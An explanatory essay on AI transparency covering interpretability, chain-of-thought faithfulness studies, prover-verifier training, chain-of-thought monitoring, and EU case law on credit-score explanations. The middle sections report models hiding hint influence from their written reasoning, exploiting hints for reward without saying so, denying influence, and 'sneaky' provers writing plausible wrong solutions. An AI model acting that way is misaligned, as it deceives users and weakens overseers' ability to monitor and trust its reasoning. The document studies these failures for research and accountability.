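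*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) takes a test of weak activations that Goodfire ran on a single model and repeats it on 23 open ones. The test measures how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, reading the labels for one token in the largest model, at ten seconds each, would take 33 days without a break.

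This objection overstates the work needed to answer a particular question. Keeping nearly all of a model's predictions intact takes far more neurons than explaining why it answered "Austin", which required only a handful of groups of neurons. The objection is fair when the goal is to understand the whole model by reading it.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) accepts much of the claim about neurons but argues that something like superposition does occur in the residual stream, where there is much more need to save space. If so, a researcher could know what every neuron adds to the stream and still have trouble interpreting the total. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether it applies to models with secret designs, which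 include the most capable models.

### Who gains the understanding

For now, mostly specialists can understand models from their published weights, and some of the best-equipped have lowered their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind moved from reverse-engineering networks to more immediate problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, where full understanding used to be the main goal and the team now works more on catching misbehaviour and tracing its causes. Lindsey also lists the need to explain those causes in a form the public can understand, which suggests that the team doesn't expect the public to read attribution graphs.

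AI agents may let more people study open models. In *J-space, open models*, Elie describes having an idea while reading an Anthropic paper and letting the company's model Fable run experiments on open models almost unaided. Elie would never have had the time to do them alone. Elie, who claims no expertise, suspects the experimental design wouldn't make total sense to an expert. Open weights and an agent were enough to produce results, which Elie spent some time understanding, but an expert would have to judge whether they answer the question.

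An ordinary user gets much less from published weights. Suppose a bank builds a chatbot on an open model, and it tells an applicant that she has little chance of a loan. She can download the weights, but she can't learn the reason from them. A specialist could run the model on her words and try to trace the answer, but only if the bank handed over its added instructions and any further training it had given the model. Even then, judging by Lindsey and colleagues' experience, the attempt would fail more often than it succeeded. If it did succeed, someone would still have to explain the result in terms she could use.

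A user can benefit from other people's access to a model's weights. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models that had gone through this training. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining individual neurons helped to show how. Examining neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in other open models. Anyone with the right skills can repeat these checks, and a user can rely on the results without understanding neurons herself. With a closed model, she depends on checks by the company's staff and anyone else it gives access.

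## Written reasoning that reads well but leaves things out

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer. Most readers can follow this text, but it may leave out what produced the answer. By contrast, anyone can inspect a model's published weights, though few people can follow what they find.

Researchers call this text a chain of thought. At first, people got one by telling a model to think step by step. Newer "reasoning models" write one unprompted, often thousands of tokens long, because companies train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Writing steps down helps because a language model predicts each token from everything before it, including what it has already written. If it writes that 17 × 24 is 408, it can use the 408 later without calculating it again. The text is therefore part of the calculation, but most of the calculation behind each token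 happens in the network's layers and isn't written down.

Readers take a chain of thought for a view of the model's internals because it comes before the answer and looks like a student's working. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

Suppose a bank's chatbot reads an applicant's file, where a branch manager has typed "I'd refuse this one". The chatbot writes three clear paragraphs about the applicant's debts and recommends refusal. The applicant can follow every sentence, but if the manager's note led to the refusal, she will waste her appeal arguing about her debts. Doran and colleagues would call this system comprehensible but opaque.

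### The hint test

Researchers plant notes like the manager's on purpose, to find out how often the written reasoning mentions them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the procedure:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question. Say it picks C.
2. The researcher asks the same question again and adds a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
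3. If the model now picks B, the researcher concludes that the hint influenced it. All other cases drop out.
4. A second language model reads the chain of thought in the remaining cases and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

acknowledgement rate = influenced cases that acknowledge the hint / all influenced cases

The test is clever because the researcher doesn't have to understand the network to know one thing that affected the answer. But it covers only that one influence, so an explanation that passes may still leave out others.

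Young reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, which used six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint 25 per cent of the time when it had changed the model's answer. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, did so 39 per cent of the time. Written reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so readers could not take detail as a sign of completeness. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. Older kinds of model probably did worse, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models.

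Young then tested 12 open models on 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, nearly double its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and the judge was more lenient.

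Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged a hint supposedly taken from a stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, and the professor's opinion 53.9 per cent of the time. The rate was lowest, at 35.5 per cent, when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given before. The branch manager's note is most like the professor's opinion.

These figures depend heavily on the scoring method. Young also tried a second method, which accepted any text containing certain keywords and sent only the rest to a panel of judges. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. The main judge had counted a text only if it both mentioned the hint and relied on it to reach the answer. Presumably many texts named the professor, so a reader would at least know about the hint, but then presented the answer as the result of independent reasoning.

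Many users never see the full chain of thought. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) leaves out several leading closed models because the companies provide only summaries of the reasoning. Other people read just the final answer. A rough keyword count by Young found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young describes this as suppression, which seems too strong because a short answer leaves out most of the working anyway, but people who read only the answer still miss the hint.

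### Telling models to report hints

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested whether 11 models would mention hints more often if asked to report them. With an ordinary instruction to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7 per cent of trials. Telling them that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. When they were told to check the question for hints, suggested answers or metadata tags, and to report any they noticed, the rate rose to 100 per cent. In a follow-up with more kinds of hint, it was 85 to 90 per cent.

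Mehta's 20.7 per cent is not comparable with Anthropic's 25 per cent, because Mehta counted every trial, including those where the hint had no apparent effect. In one such trial, a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored the tag, explained what GDP is and gave the right answer. Mehta counted this as a failure to acknowledge the hint, although the explanation left out nothing that led to the answer.

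The 100 per cent reporting rate looks more like compliance with the instruction than insight. When Mehta gave the same instruction with questions that contained no hints, 68.2 per cent of responses still counted as reporting one. If half the questions in a set had hints and these rates held, about four in ten reports would describe hints that didn't exist.

Both numbers also depend partly on how the responses were scored. Software searched them for words such as "hint", "tag" and "metadata", so "I checked and found no hints" would have counted as a report. A model could hardly respond to the instruction without using one of these words. Mehta acknowledges that nobody checked the software's classifications by hand. The models may therefore have invented hints less than 68.2 per cent of the time, but the 100 per cent figure is no more reliable.

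Even an accurate report would show only that a model can find a tag in a question, not that it can tell whether the tag changed its answer. The instruction also seems to have changed how the models answered. In a further experiment, their accuracy fell from 43.6 to 27.7 per cent, and the rate at which they chose the hinted answer rose from 29.5 to 53.2 per cent. Mehta did not match the questions across conditions, so some of the difference may be due to chance, but a drop in accuracy that large is hard to dismiss. A bank that used such an instruction might get more disclosures from its chatbot but worse decisions.

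Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint and whether it had influenced them. After the ordinary instruction, they confirmed noticing it in 99.4 per cent of trials, and Mehta concludes that they had deliberately left it out. Their answers don't establish this, because the question was leading and the models could still see the hint in the conversation. Mehta also lists 317 trials in which a model followed a hint without mentioning it and then denied it, which is hard to reconcile with the 99.4 per cent figure unless the models were denying that the hint had influenced them. A better test would use hints that change only some answers and check whether the models correctly report which ones.

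### What incomplete reasoning can still reveal

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test treats every omission as unfaithful. A network's calculation involves far more than a few paragraphs can list, so a text that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

To test this, they took texts that never mentioned the hint, replaced each with three dots and checked whether the model's answer changed. With the professor hint, it changed for roughly 20 to 40 per cent of the texts from one small Llama model, and mostly for less than 20 per cent from two others. In those cases the written reasoning had helped to produce the answer. Similarly, the manager's note could lead the bank's chatbot to write about debts, and those paragraphs could lead it to recommend refusal. The paragraphs would then be a real cause of the refusal,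 but the applicant still wouldn't learn about the note.

Their second argument is less convincing. They generated many texts per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* texts would mention the hint. For a small Gemma model and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90 per cent with 16 texts. They take the rise with *k* as evidence that many omissions come from a lack of room, but the chance rises with *k* whenever any of the texts mention the hint. If each text had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning it, the chance for 16 texts would be 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89 per cent. The applicant gets only one text, so their chance of seeing the hint mentioned would still be 13 per cent.

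In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, gives better evidence that incomplete reasoning is useful. Researchers gave three models mathematics problems that were too hard for them and whose answers they could not easily guess. Each problem came with a clue, so a model that got the answer right must have used it. Some clues stated the answer, while others took work, such as counting the characters in a line of Latin and adding 4,002.

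The researchers examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without writing steps down. The text plausibly omitted both any mention of the clue and the steps of working it out in only three of those runs.

This standard is fairly relaxed. In an example METR invented, the model writes that it saw some numbers in a dream and then combines them correctly. The text passes because it includes the arithmetic, although it would mislead a reader about where the numbers came from. When the researchers required the text to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even with complex clues.

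METR also showed another language model the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and had it decide whether the solver had used a clue. It caught 99.3 per cent of the runs in which the solver had used one and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the others. The texts evidently contained the information needed to tell, though a person might not have noticed it.

Whether a model mentions a clue seems to depend on how difficult the clue is. *Unspoken Hints* likewise found that models often refer to hints in the form of equations but use plain answers without mentioning them. A model will probably need to write down part of a complicated plan, but it can follow a manager's one-line note or act on a prejudice about an applicant's name or address without working anything out. Written reasoning is therefore least dependable for revealing simple influences like these, which a refused applicant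 has most reason to worry about.

Future models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring chains of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warn that the opportunity to do so may be fragile and ask developers to consider how their design choices affect it. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it reason outside the usual sequence of steps. METR's result will cover fewer problems as models become able to work out more before they write anything.

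### Training models to write solutions people can check

A person may not need to know how a model reached its answer if she can tell from the text whether the answer is right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call text that can be checked this way legible. They distinguish legibility from explainability, which concerns how the model reasoned, and note that a text can have either without the other.

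In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem several times and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Human contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimised ones.

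The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier trained with roughly a thousandth as much computing power. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover is then rewarded in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. The verifier's next round of training includes the sneaky solutions, so the same trick stops working and the prover has to find another.

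In one of the problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the third round gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. The working is orderly, and a hurried reader could easily miss its one wrong number.

The goal is a verifier that accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover (completeness) and rejects every incorrect one from any prover of the same kind (soundness). No real verifier meets this goal, but the training helped people. By the end, the contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the starting model's, and far more of the solutions were correct. However, the contractors became worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors as training went on, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

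The method improved accuracy only half as much as rewarding correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the final accuracies as 60 and 80 per cent respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a "legibility tax" and suggest that one model could solve the problem while a second rewrites the solution for readers.

Kim and Lee built such a pair. On their test problems, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9 per cent of the time, so rewriting lost almost no accuracy. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

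The rewritten solution is a post-hoc explanation. Kim and Lee call it faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, so a solution that meets this test could present a neat argument that the solver never used. This hardly matters in mathematics, because a valid argument proves the answer even if the solver didn't use it. But when a bank refuses a loan, its chatbot could write an excellent argument for the refusal, and the applicant would still not know whether that was the actual reason.

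### How readable newer models are

Training models to give correct answers can make their reasoning less readable. Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 open models. They gave two small models increasingly long opening portions of each text and measured how often the small models could then solve the problem. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its texts ranked eleventh in usefulness to the small models.

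Accuracy and usefulness had a weak negative correlation overall (−0.39), so Roytburg and colleagues overstate the result when they say the best performers ranked lowest. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the three most accurate models and came first for usefulness, and DeepSeek-R1 came third. Small models are also only a stand-in for people, who may have trouble with different things.

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, found that text from leading models contained more rare word sequences, more nouns used as verbs and more sentences with inanimate subjects than paraphrases did. It also had more clauses that drop the word "that", as in "the answer the model gave". Earlier research had found that such constructions slow readers down. The effects were smaller in essays and differed between models. Physics arXiv Blog (2026), in *AI writing has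 become harder to read. This is why*, quotes the researchers' explanation that work on mathematics, code and reasoning creates pressure for "information density rather than successful communication".

Asking readers which format they like may not fix this. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared six ways of laying out a model's reasoning. People preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they checked answers better with plain step-by-step text. With the formats they preferred, they more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and they also reported high trust and little willingness to verify what they read.

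## The Austrian credit score: a formula is not an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that assesses how likely people are to pay their bills, had scored her automatically, and the operator concluded that she was too great a risk. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know how the company had arrived at her score. Her dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose 2025 judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), is now the leading one on what people can demand to know about such a score.

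### A good score and a refusal

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it owed her nothing beyond what it had already sent. The company lost in October 2019, and the ruling became final. But the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already complied, although it had told CK nothing new. She then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court.

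The company had sent her a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". That statement is easy to understand, but the Vienna court saw clear signs that the information she received was false. The score showed very good credit standing, and someone with that standing can presumably afford €10 a month.

She would not have learned much from "equal weighting" even if it were true. Suppose a score adds 2 points for each €1,000 of income and 2 points for each year at the same address. The weights are equal, but an income of €60,000 adds 120 points, while twenty years at one address add only 40.

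The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the company had given her on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data get the same value (whether, say, the ages 30 and 39 count alike).

To let her check all this, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The expert wanted at least 25 comparable cases, not anonymised, according to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), the opinion of an Advocate General, an adviser whose views do not bind the CJEU. Before ordering any of this, the Vienna court asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires.

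### The Court's reasoning

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented, but in both of these cases she can still ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to learn that such a decision exists, what it means for her and "the logic involved", a phrase whose meaning is disputed. Article 12 requires the answer to be concise, transparent, intelligible, easily accessible and in plain language. "Transparent" here describes the information rather than the system, so it is closer to what most researchers would call "understandable".

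The CJEU had already ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, the phone operator could have blamed the score, and the scoring company could have said that it only supplies numbers.

In CK's case, the Court started with the word "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", and the English and German words can mean either that people can understand the information or that it is worth having. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be both understandable and worth having. The information is also meant to help people contest decisions, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons, so the Court read Article 15(1)(h) as giving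 them a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.

A company therefore can't satisfy the GDPR merely by sending a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also can't excuse itself by saying its method is too complicated to explain. The expert had made the formula the main item on the list, and the Court's main objection was that most people couldn't use it.

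For profiles like CK's, the Court suggested that the Vienna court "could" find it enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, but it left the decision to that court. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, goes further than the judgment by listing the effect of such changes among the things a company has to explain.

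### A score of 420

Suppose another agency uses this formula and requires 480 points:

score = 400 + 5 × years at address + 2 × income in €1,000s − 60 × arrears

An applicant has lived at her address for four years, earns €30,000 and has one unpaid bill on file. Her score is 400 + 20 + 60 − 60 = 420, so the agency reports her as a bad risk.

With the formula, she can redo the calculation. She can also see that one arrear removes as many points as twelve years at the same address add, and work out every way to gain the missing 60 points: no arrear, twelve more years at her address, €30,000 more income, or a combination such as six more years and €15,000 more. This takes some algebra, which many people would not want to do just after losing a phone contract.

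The alternative is to tell her in one sentence that without the arrear, her score would have been 480 and she would have passed. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the bank's statement that it would have lent to an applicant with debts below 9,000. If she paid that bill on time, she immediately knows which record to challenge.

The Court's objection to complex formulas hardly applies to one this short. An agency could send the applicant both the formula and the sentence, which would be more helpful than either alone. Real scores are probably more complicated, since the expert's list includes intervals and values taken from indexes or the land register. The apartment experiments showed that length also matters.

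### What the sentence about the arrear hides

The applicant would have passed with exactly the minimum score. If she had earned €29,000 and had no unpaid bill, she would have scored 478 and failed. She also doesn't learn from the sentence that the time she has lived at her address counts. A neighbour with the same income and the same unpaid bill, but sixteen years in the building, scores 480 and gets the contract. The applicant might well think this unfair to people who rent or have recently moved to the country, but the sentence gives her no reason to raise the issue.

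Worse, different formulas can produce the same sentence. Suppose the agency starts everyone at 430 instead of 400 and takes 30 points off anyone who lives in her district. She still scores 420, and without the arrear she would still have scored 480. The letter would be identical and just as true, but she would not learn about the district penalty from it. Removing the penalty alone would raise her score only to 450, so a search for single changes that reverse the refusal would not find it.

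Someone also has to choose which change to report. cdbf.ch's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, considers this kind of information a good method and refers readers to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who set out the technique for automated decisions in 2018. Their approach is to look for the nearest case with the desired result, by finding the changed data *x′* that minimise

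λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

*x* is the applicant's actual data, *x′* is the changed data, *f*(*x′*) is the score for the changed data, and *y* is the score she wants. The first term penalises the difference between *f*(*x′*) and *y*, λ sets the weight of that penalty, and *d* is the distance between *x* and *x′*.

The distance *d* is hard to define because years, euros and arrears have no common unit. One solution is to divide each change by how much that feature typically varies between people. If the typical variation is six years, €10,000 and one arrear, the three single changes have distances of 2, 3 and 1, and the letter mentions the arrear. If most people have no arrears and the typical variation is only a quarter of one, that distance rises to 4. The nearest change is then twelve more years at her address, which is true but useless to her. An agency that wanted to avoid discussing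 its arrears data could get this answer just by choosing its units.

A counterfactual also describes what would have changed a past decision. Paying the bill today may not remove it from her file, and the agency may have a new formula by the time she applies again.

### Checking the answer

Richard de la Tour thought the company's information should let CK confirm an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The CJEU left this test out of its answer, but it did require the company to explain the difference between the good score it had sent her and the profile that apparently led to the refusal. It also noted that she can check her own personal data under another part of Article 15.

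His test is hard to meet without the formula, which he thought companies need not disclose. The hypothetical applicant cannot check the sentence about the arrears. Even the formula would not be enough, because an agency could make one up that happens to give 420. The expert therefore wanted other people's cases, because a fake formula is unlikely to fit 25 of them.

But the comparison cases would reveal the formula. The invented score has four unknown numbers, the starting 400 and the three weights. Anyone with four cases that are different enough can solve for all of them and use a fifth as a check. A real score would take more cases, but a list good enough to verify it could reveal much of what the company wants to keep secret. The list would also expose other people's finances. Richard de la Tour suggested anonymising the examples, which would protect those people but not the company's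 secret.

### The trade secret defence

Austrian law generally ruled out access to information when providing it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case. A company that claims secrecy must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant can see. The decision can go against her, but the GDPR's preamble says that it should not result in a refusal to provide all information.

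The CJEU interprets EU law and doesn't decide the dispute itself, as its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains. The Vienna court therefore still had to determine what CK should receive, more than five years after she had won.

### Rulings since 2025

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the judgment on 21 October 2026, in four cases against the credit agency SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one claimant who had received a table of scores with a rating for each type of data on a scale of plus and minus signs. His estimated probability of paying ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent in enquiries from the same bank, and the letter didn't explain why.

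The German court held that if a score decided whether someone got a contract, SCHUFA must explain how it arrives at these ratings and how it weights the types of data against each other. It must also address obvious puzzles, such as scores that far apart. SCHUFA does not have to disclose the formula or describe every step, but it cannot refuse to explain by making a general claim of secrecy. On this reading, a letter containing only the sentence about the arrear would probably fall short, because it gives no weights.

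SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026). The lower court in Dresden had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed the claimants, and must now rehear the cases. The claimants' task is now easier, because if SCHUFA sent a company a score and a refusal followed soon afterwards, courts will presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA can cast doubt on that.

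Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), likewise requires an actual automated decision with real effects, not just the possibility of one. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, objects that people therefore get an explanation only after they have lost the loan or the flat. Someone who wants to correct a misleading score before applying for a mortgage cannot get an explanation until they have applied and been rejected.

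The German court also found no right under the GDPR to learn how scientifically sound a score is. An applicant can find out that an arrear lowers her score by 60 points, but not whether people with one arrear default more often. She is much like a medical student who knew MYCIN's tetracycline rule but not the reason for it.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI. Article 13 requires the provider, which develops the system, to supply instructions and make the system transparent enough for the deployer, which uses it, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. These requirements are meant to inform the phone company, and CK would get nothing from them directly.

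Article 86 lets people like her ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions that a person made with the help of the system's output. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and only to AI, so it may not cover a formula that somebody wrote by hand. The GDPR does not distinguish between such formulas and AI.

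Neither article is much use to a refused customer yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, with an original start date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed, so applicants probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either.

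### Disclosure and communication

Courts and legislators have thus mostly asked companies to explain their systems, not to open them. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) argues that this is a mistake. It distinguishes disclosure, in which outsiders get the actual documents, data or code, from communication, in which the holder of a secret describes it to them. Communication can be much easier to understand, but the party with the most to hide decides what to include.

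Their example from outside AI is the European Central Bank. Under pressure to be more open, the bank argued that transparency also means structuring information so that the public can understand it, and resisted releasing the raw material. They see the same tactic in explanations of AI systems. A company can keep its model secret, offer a post-hoc explanation that nobody outside can check, and call that transparency.

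They examined a draft of the AI Act and found that providers could comply with Article 13 by supplying instructions and performance statistics while revealing little about how a system works. They also noted criticism that the draft gave individuals no right to information. Article 86 has since addressed that criticism, but it does so by requiring more communication.

Busuioc and colleagues cite Rudin's reply to the common argument that formulas should be kept secret because people will game them. Rudin argues that in a well-designed system, gaming the score means doing what the system is supposed to encourage. Applicants who learn that an arrear takes 60 points off their score may pay their bills. If they can raise their scores by doing something irrelevant, the formula is flawed, and secrecy hides the flaw without fixing it.

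CK's case strongly supports their main objection, because the company controlled the explanation she received and it appears to have been false. The judgment weakens their worry that nobody can check such explanations, since a court or authority can now demand the protected material. The court or authority could run the real formula on the applicant's data and discover the penalty for her district, which she could not have found from the letter.

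But someone has to ask first. The Court's procedure starts when a company claims that the information is protected, so an agency that sends a plausible but misleading letter and never mentions secrets doesn't trigger it. Data protection authorities can investigate anyway, but they need a reason to look. CK had a reason to ask because her good score plainly contradicted the refusal. The applicant with the arrear has no such reason, since the letter is consistent and true, and would probably just pay the bill.

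The review is also confidential and concerns one person's access. A judge who sees a single file may not notice that a formula leads to far more refusals in one district than in another, and the authority's staff have a duty of secrecy. Busuioc and colleagues want journalists and researchers to have access too, since they can report problems on behalf of people who lack the time or training to examine a model. They accept that disclosure alone is not enough, and CK could have done little with a formula full of land-register values. She needed an explanation she could use, and someone independent of the company who could check it against the formula.

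## A municipal recruitment tool: transparency of the process around the model

An applicant for a municipal job answers a chatbot's interview questions, is later rejected, and asks why she was not chosen. The chatbot's score is probably part of the answer, but somebody also decided what the job required, turned those requirements into interview questions, chose how many candidates to meet in person and picked one of them. Even a perfect explanation of her score would leave out those decisions. Scoring and deciding were also separate in the Austrian credit dispute, where one company calculated CK's score and another refused her the contract.

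### From the algorithm to its surroundings

In their influential paper *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford dispute the idea that seeing a system is enough to understand and govern it, and they set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. They want people to look inside the software and also at how it connects with the people and organisations around it. For the applicant, this would mean following her application from the job advert to the final choice.

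Openness also achieves little unless somebody uses it. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning informed people who are willing to examine it and object. One of their examples is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. The government made it open source so that anyone could explore its details. The developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation, and felt that people contested the results less because the model was open. This was an impression rather than a measurement, but it is plausible, because people can easily take "open source" to mean that somebody has checked the model.

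Even insiders may not be able to check a model. A developer who worked on Pensim2, a British government simulation of pensions, told Kolkman that they had no idea how its parameters had been developed. As an outside reviewer, the US Congressional Budget Office was well placed to review Pensim2 because it used the same type of model, but that also made it unlikely to ask whether this was the right type to use.

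Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, prefer "transparency in AI" to "algorithmic transparency", because people already use the narrower phrase for much more than algorithms. They cite a report on algorithmic transparency that lists seven things to address. Only one is the algorithm, and the others are data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage. Larsson and Heintz think XAI concentrates too much on the model, and they add six aspects from law, the social sciences and the humanities. In the case of a recruitment tool, these might look as follows:

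- Ownership: the company that sells the tool may treat its code and data as trade secrets.
- Abuse of disclosure: applicants who know how the tool scores answers could recite whatever it rewards.
- Literacy: an applicant who knows little about data and algorithms will get less out of the same information.
- Metaphors: the words and symbols a company uses to describe a calculation affect what people expect of it. "Interview", for example, suggests that somebody is listening.
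- Data markets: companies trade personal data so widely that people can hardly trace where it came from.
- Personalised outcomes: each applicant sees only her own result, and a supervisory agency with limited access may not notice that the tool disadvantages a whole group.

This list mixes transparency with understandability. Ownership, data markets and personalised outcomes limit what people can inspect, while literacy and metaphors affect how they understand it. The risk of abuse is a reason to disclose less. A term that covers all six items is not much more precise than "algorithmic transparency", although Larsson and Heintz describe theirs as less ambiguous.

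A later chapter, *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023), regroups the subject into explanation, mediation (how words, symbols and pictures convey the explanation), literacy, and the legal trade-off between openness and secrecy. It also warns that policies to improve literacy can shift the work of scrutinizing AI onto individuals. For example, a rejected applicant would have to teach herself about recruitment software, even though the municipality could have examined it before buying it.

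### Drawing the hiring process

In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) describe an assessment that a municipality commissioned while considering a commercial recruitment tool. They worked on it with an auditing firm that Brännström co-owns. The firm was paid for the assessment but not for the research.

Brännström and colleagues call a system transparent to people in a given role if they can get the answers they legitimately need from it. A question is answerable if the information that would settle it exists in the process and the person asking can get at it. To check this, the researchers mapped the process. They held more than ten hours of interviews with recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and representatives of the company that made the tool, read both organisations' documents, and drew diagrams that they checked with the people involved.

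The diagrams contain sites and channels. A site is a piece of information, such as a CV, a score or a shortlist. A channel is a step that turns some sites into others, such as a calculation or a meeting. Arrows connect them in a network that runs from the first inputs to the final decision and never loops back. People and software both appear as channels, so a single diagram can show a manager's judgement next to a neural network's output. Readers can expand a channel into a smaller network to see more detail.

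The municipality's existing process for senior jobs has eight channels. A candidate submits a CV. A recruiter and the hiring manager each score it on a four-point scale, using a requirement profile for the job. They then meet to agree on a shortlist. An outside company gives the shortlisted candidates a personality test, and the municipality interviews them about their skills. The recruiter checks references, and the hiring manager makes the final choice.

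The tool first removes candidates who don't meet a hard requirement, such as having a driving licence. It interviews the others by chat, scores their answers using fixed rules and language models, and ranks the candidates by total score. Human evaluators, rather than the tool, score a minority of candidates.

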